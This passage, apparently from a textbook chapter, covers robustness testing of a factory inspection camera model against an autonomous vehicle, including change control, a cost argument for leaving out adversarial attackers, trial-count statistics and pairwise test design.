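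Seemingly harmless changes can have large effects. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds of a standard set of inspection pictures with random textures, which lowered the scores of popular methods by 1.7 to 16 points and sometimes changed their ranking. A new belt would usually be a milder change than a random texture, but it could still make the current model the wrong choice.

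*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) points out that some inspections depend on the number, position and proportions of components. Dimmer light lowers the components' contrast with the background, and moving the camera back makes them smaller and shifts their positions in the picture. A network that checks whether a box holds four screws could then fail even though every screw is still visible.

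Sometimes a factory deliberately widens the range of conditions. *Robust Component Detection for Flexible Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that finds components without the trays that normally hold them in place, so that the line can switch products more easily. Its accuracy ranged from 91.5% with the components lit from behind to 95.1% with them lit from the front. The added flexibility may be worth the errors if the robot can try again, but the model now has to handle a source of error that the trays used to remove.

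A station with several cameras and lamps has many more conditions to test. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) combined 12 camera views with 10 kinds of lighting, for a total of 120 set-ups. Photographing 999 objects in each produced 119,880 pictures.

The claim that a factory line has a narrow range of conditions is correct for one station at one time, but much weaker for a whole factory over several years.

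### Rechecking the range after each change

Change control is a procedure for keeping the threat model up to date. For the belt camera it could work like this:

1. Anyone who plans to change the lamp, lens, supplier, belt speed, camera settings or product tells the engineers first.
2. The engineers measure the likely shifts again and compare them with the stated limits.
3. If the values are within the limits, they run a short test on a stored set of good and defective reference parts.
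4. If a value is outside its limit, or the short test fails, they undo the change or widen the range, retrain the model and repeat the full test.

The short test reliably finds only large problems. With 50 scratched reference parts, a change that makes the model miss 10% of scratches has a 0.5% chance of going unnoticed. If the model misses 3%, the chance is 22%.

A change meant to improve the pictures can help one model and hurt another, so it needs to be tested with each. In *Robust AD*, automatic white balance, a camera setting that corrects colours, raised PatchCore's score on circuit boards under changed lighting from 73.9% to 81.6%, but lowered the score of another method, GNL, from 20.2% to 11.8%.

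Gradual changes, such as a fading lamp, need scheduled checks because nobody makes a decision that would prompt one. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that most anomaly detectors could also detect drift. If the station normally flags 2% of parts, it should flag about 4 in 200, so 15 would be a clear warning. The cause could be a bad batch of steel rather than the lamp, but the grey tile in the corner of the picture would show whether the light had changed.

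Engineers have less time for this procedure when the factory introduces a new product, because production is meant to start quickly. Roming and colleagues argue that their method suits such changes, since engineers can add pictures of the new product to the store without retraining the network. But the engineers still need defective examples of the new product to measure how many defects the method misses.

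### Leaving attackers out

A developer can exclude attackers from a threat model if they say so and have a good reason. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued that most companies don't need models that resist attacks, because such models are expensive and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They estimate that training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model.

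They compare the expected cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack defeats the ordinary model and that the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the ordinary model's error rate is $(1-p)(1-A)+p$ and the robust model's is $1-A+z$. These are equal when

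$$z=pA$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks affect 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 percentage points. This leaves out the extra cost of training.

Attacks may cost more than ordinary errors. If an attack costs $c_a$ and an ordinary error costs $c_n$, the same comparison gives

$$z=\frac{c_a\,pA}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

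For the belt camera, suppose one part in a million is an attack, an attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, and the model is 97% accurate. The factory should then accept a loss of at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures in exchange for a defence. The ResNet-50 trained against small pixel changes, described earlier, lost more than 20 points.

Raff and colleagues also note that attackers are less likely to target an internal model that doesn't deal with customers. The belt camera fits this description as long as it inspects the factory's own parts. But if it inspects deliveries, a supplier who gets paid only for accepted parts has a reason to disguise defects. The factory may still not need a robust model, since random manual checks could catch painted-over scratches more cheaply, but its threat model should include the supplier. It should also require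 ordinary computer security for the camera and model, because an intruder who can replace the software doesn't need to alter any parts.

### How many trials a claim needs

A narrow range of conditions lets the factory test every combination. If four factors matter on the line (lamp output, blur, dust on the lens and part position) and the engineers test each at three levels, there are $3^4=81$ combinations. Driving, even when described crudely with twelve factors at four levels each, has $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million.

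By the same calculation as for held-out corruptions, about 300 independent trials without a failure in one condition give 95% confidence that the failure rate there is under 1%.

| | Factory line | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 81 | 16.8 million |
| Trials at 300 per condition | 24,300 | 5 billion |
| Time at one trial per second | Under 7 hours | 160 years |

If the model passes in all 81 conditions, the engineers can claim with the same 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1% in every one of them. If the rate were 1% or more in any condition, the model would have had at most a 5% chance of passing there.

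Requiring no failures is very strict, though. Even with a failure rate of 0.1%, the model has only a 74% chance of passing in one condition and almost no chance of passing in all 81. To have an even chance of passing in all 81, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 35,000. Allowing one failure per condition makes the test less strict, but requires 473 trials per condition instead of 300.

The trials also have to be independent. Photographing one scratched part 300 times shows how the model handles that scratch, not scratches in general. To claim that the station misses under 1% of scratches, the engineers need 300 different scratched parts. They can reuse the same parts in each of the 81 conditions. If 2% of parts have scratches, the engineers must search through about 15,000 parts to find 300.

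The vehicle's developers would need the 5 billion trials only to make a claim about each condition separately. To claim an average failure rate under 1%, they would need only 300 trials drawn at random from real driving, however many conditions there were. But those trials would almost certainly include none of the rarest conditions, and a 1% rate would be far too high for many driving errors.

### Testing pairs instead of every combination

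Pairwise testing is a cheaper plan that covers every combination of levels for any two factors. The line needs only nine tests:

| Test | Lamp output | Blur | Lens covered by dust | Part offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 px | 0% | 0 mm |
| 2 | 100% | 3 px | 2.5% | 10 mm |
| 3 | 100% | 6 px | 5% | 5 mm |
| 4 | 80% | 0 px | 2.5% | 5 mm |
| 5 | 80% | 3 px | 5% | 0 mm |
| 6 | 80% | 6 px | 0% | 10 mm |
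| 7 | 60% | 0 px | 5% | 10 mm |
| 8 | 60% | 3 px | 0% | 5 mm |
| 9 | 60% | 6 px | 2.5% | 0 mm |

At 300 trials each, this takes 2,700 trials instead of 24,300. For the vehicle, 32 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of levels for any two of the twelve factors, which takes 9,600 trials instead of 5 billion.

The plan can miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. The scratch on the steel part has a contrast of 8 grey levels with 6 pixels of blur and the lamp at 60%. Suppose that dust scatters light, lowering the contrast by 10% at dust's middle level and 20% at its highest, and that the network needs a contrast of at least 7 grey levels. In test 9 the contrast is 7.2, so the network finds the scratch, and the contrast is higher in the other eight tests. With the lamp, blur and dust all at their worst, the contrast is 6.4 and the network misses the scratch.

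The belt camera's threat model doesn't cover all three corruptions at full strength, so this failure wouldn't disprove the claim of good performance. It does cover all three at half strength, which the nine tests leave out, so the engineers should add that test. They could also test the worst combination to see what happens. The vehicle's developers would have to guess which of many three-way combinations are dangerous, and the 32 tests would cover only a small share of them.

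### The line and the vehicle compared

The permissible claims below assume that both systems have passed their tests.

| | Factory line | Autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One product and a few measured shifts, with physical limits | A stated operational design domain that still contains unknown scenarios |
| Attackers | Usually excluded, with a stated reason | Included where people can alter signs or interfere with sensors |
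| Defence | Remove shifts with better equipment, then train for the rest | Broad training, several kinds of sensor, a monitor and a safe way to stop |
| Test | Every listed combination, with a recheck after each change | Known dangerous combinations, held-out conditions and long test drives |
| Permissible claim | "With 95% confidence, the station misses under 1% of scratches like those tested in each of the 81 conditions, as long as the line stays the same." | "These are the failure rates we measured in the stated domain, with separate results for each difficult condition. Some combinations remain untested." |
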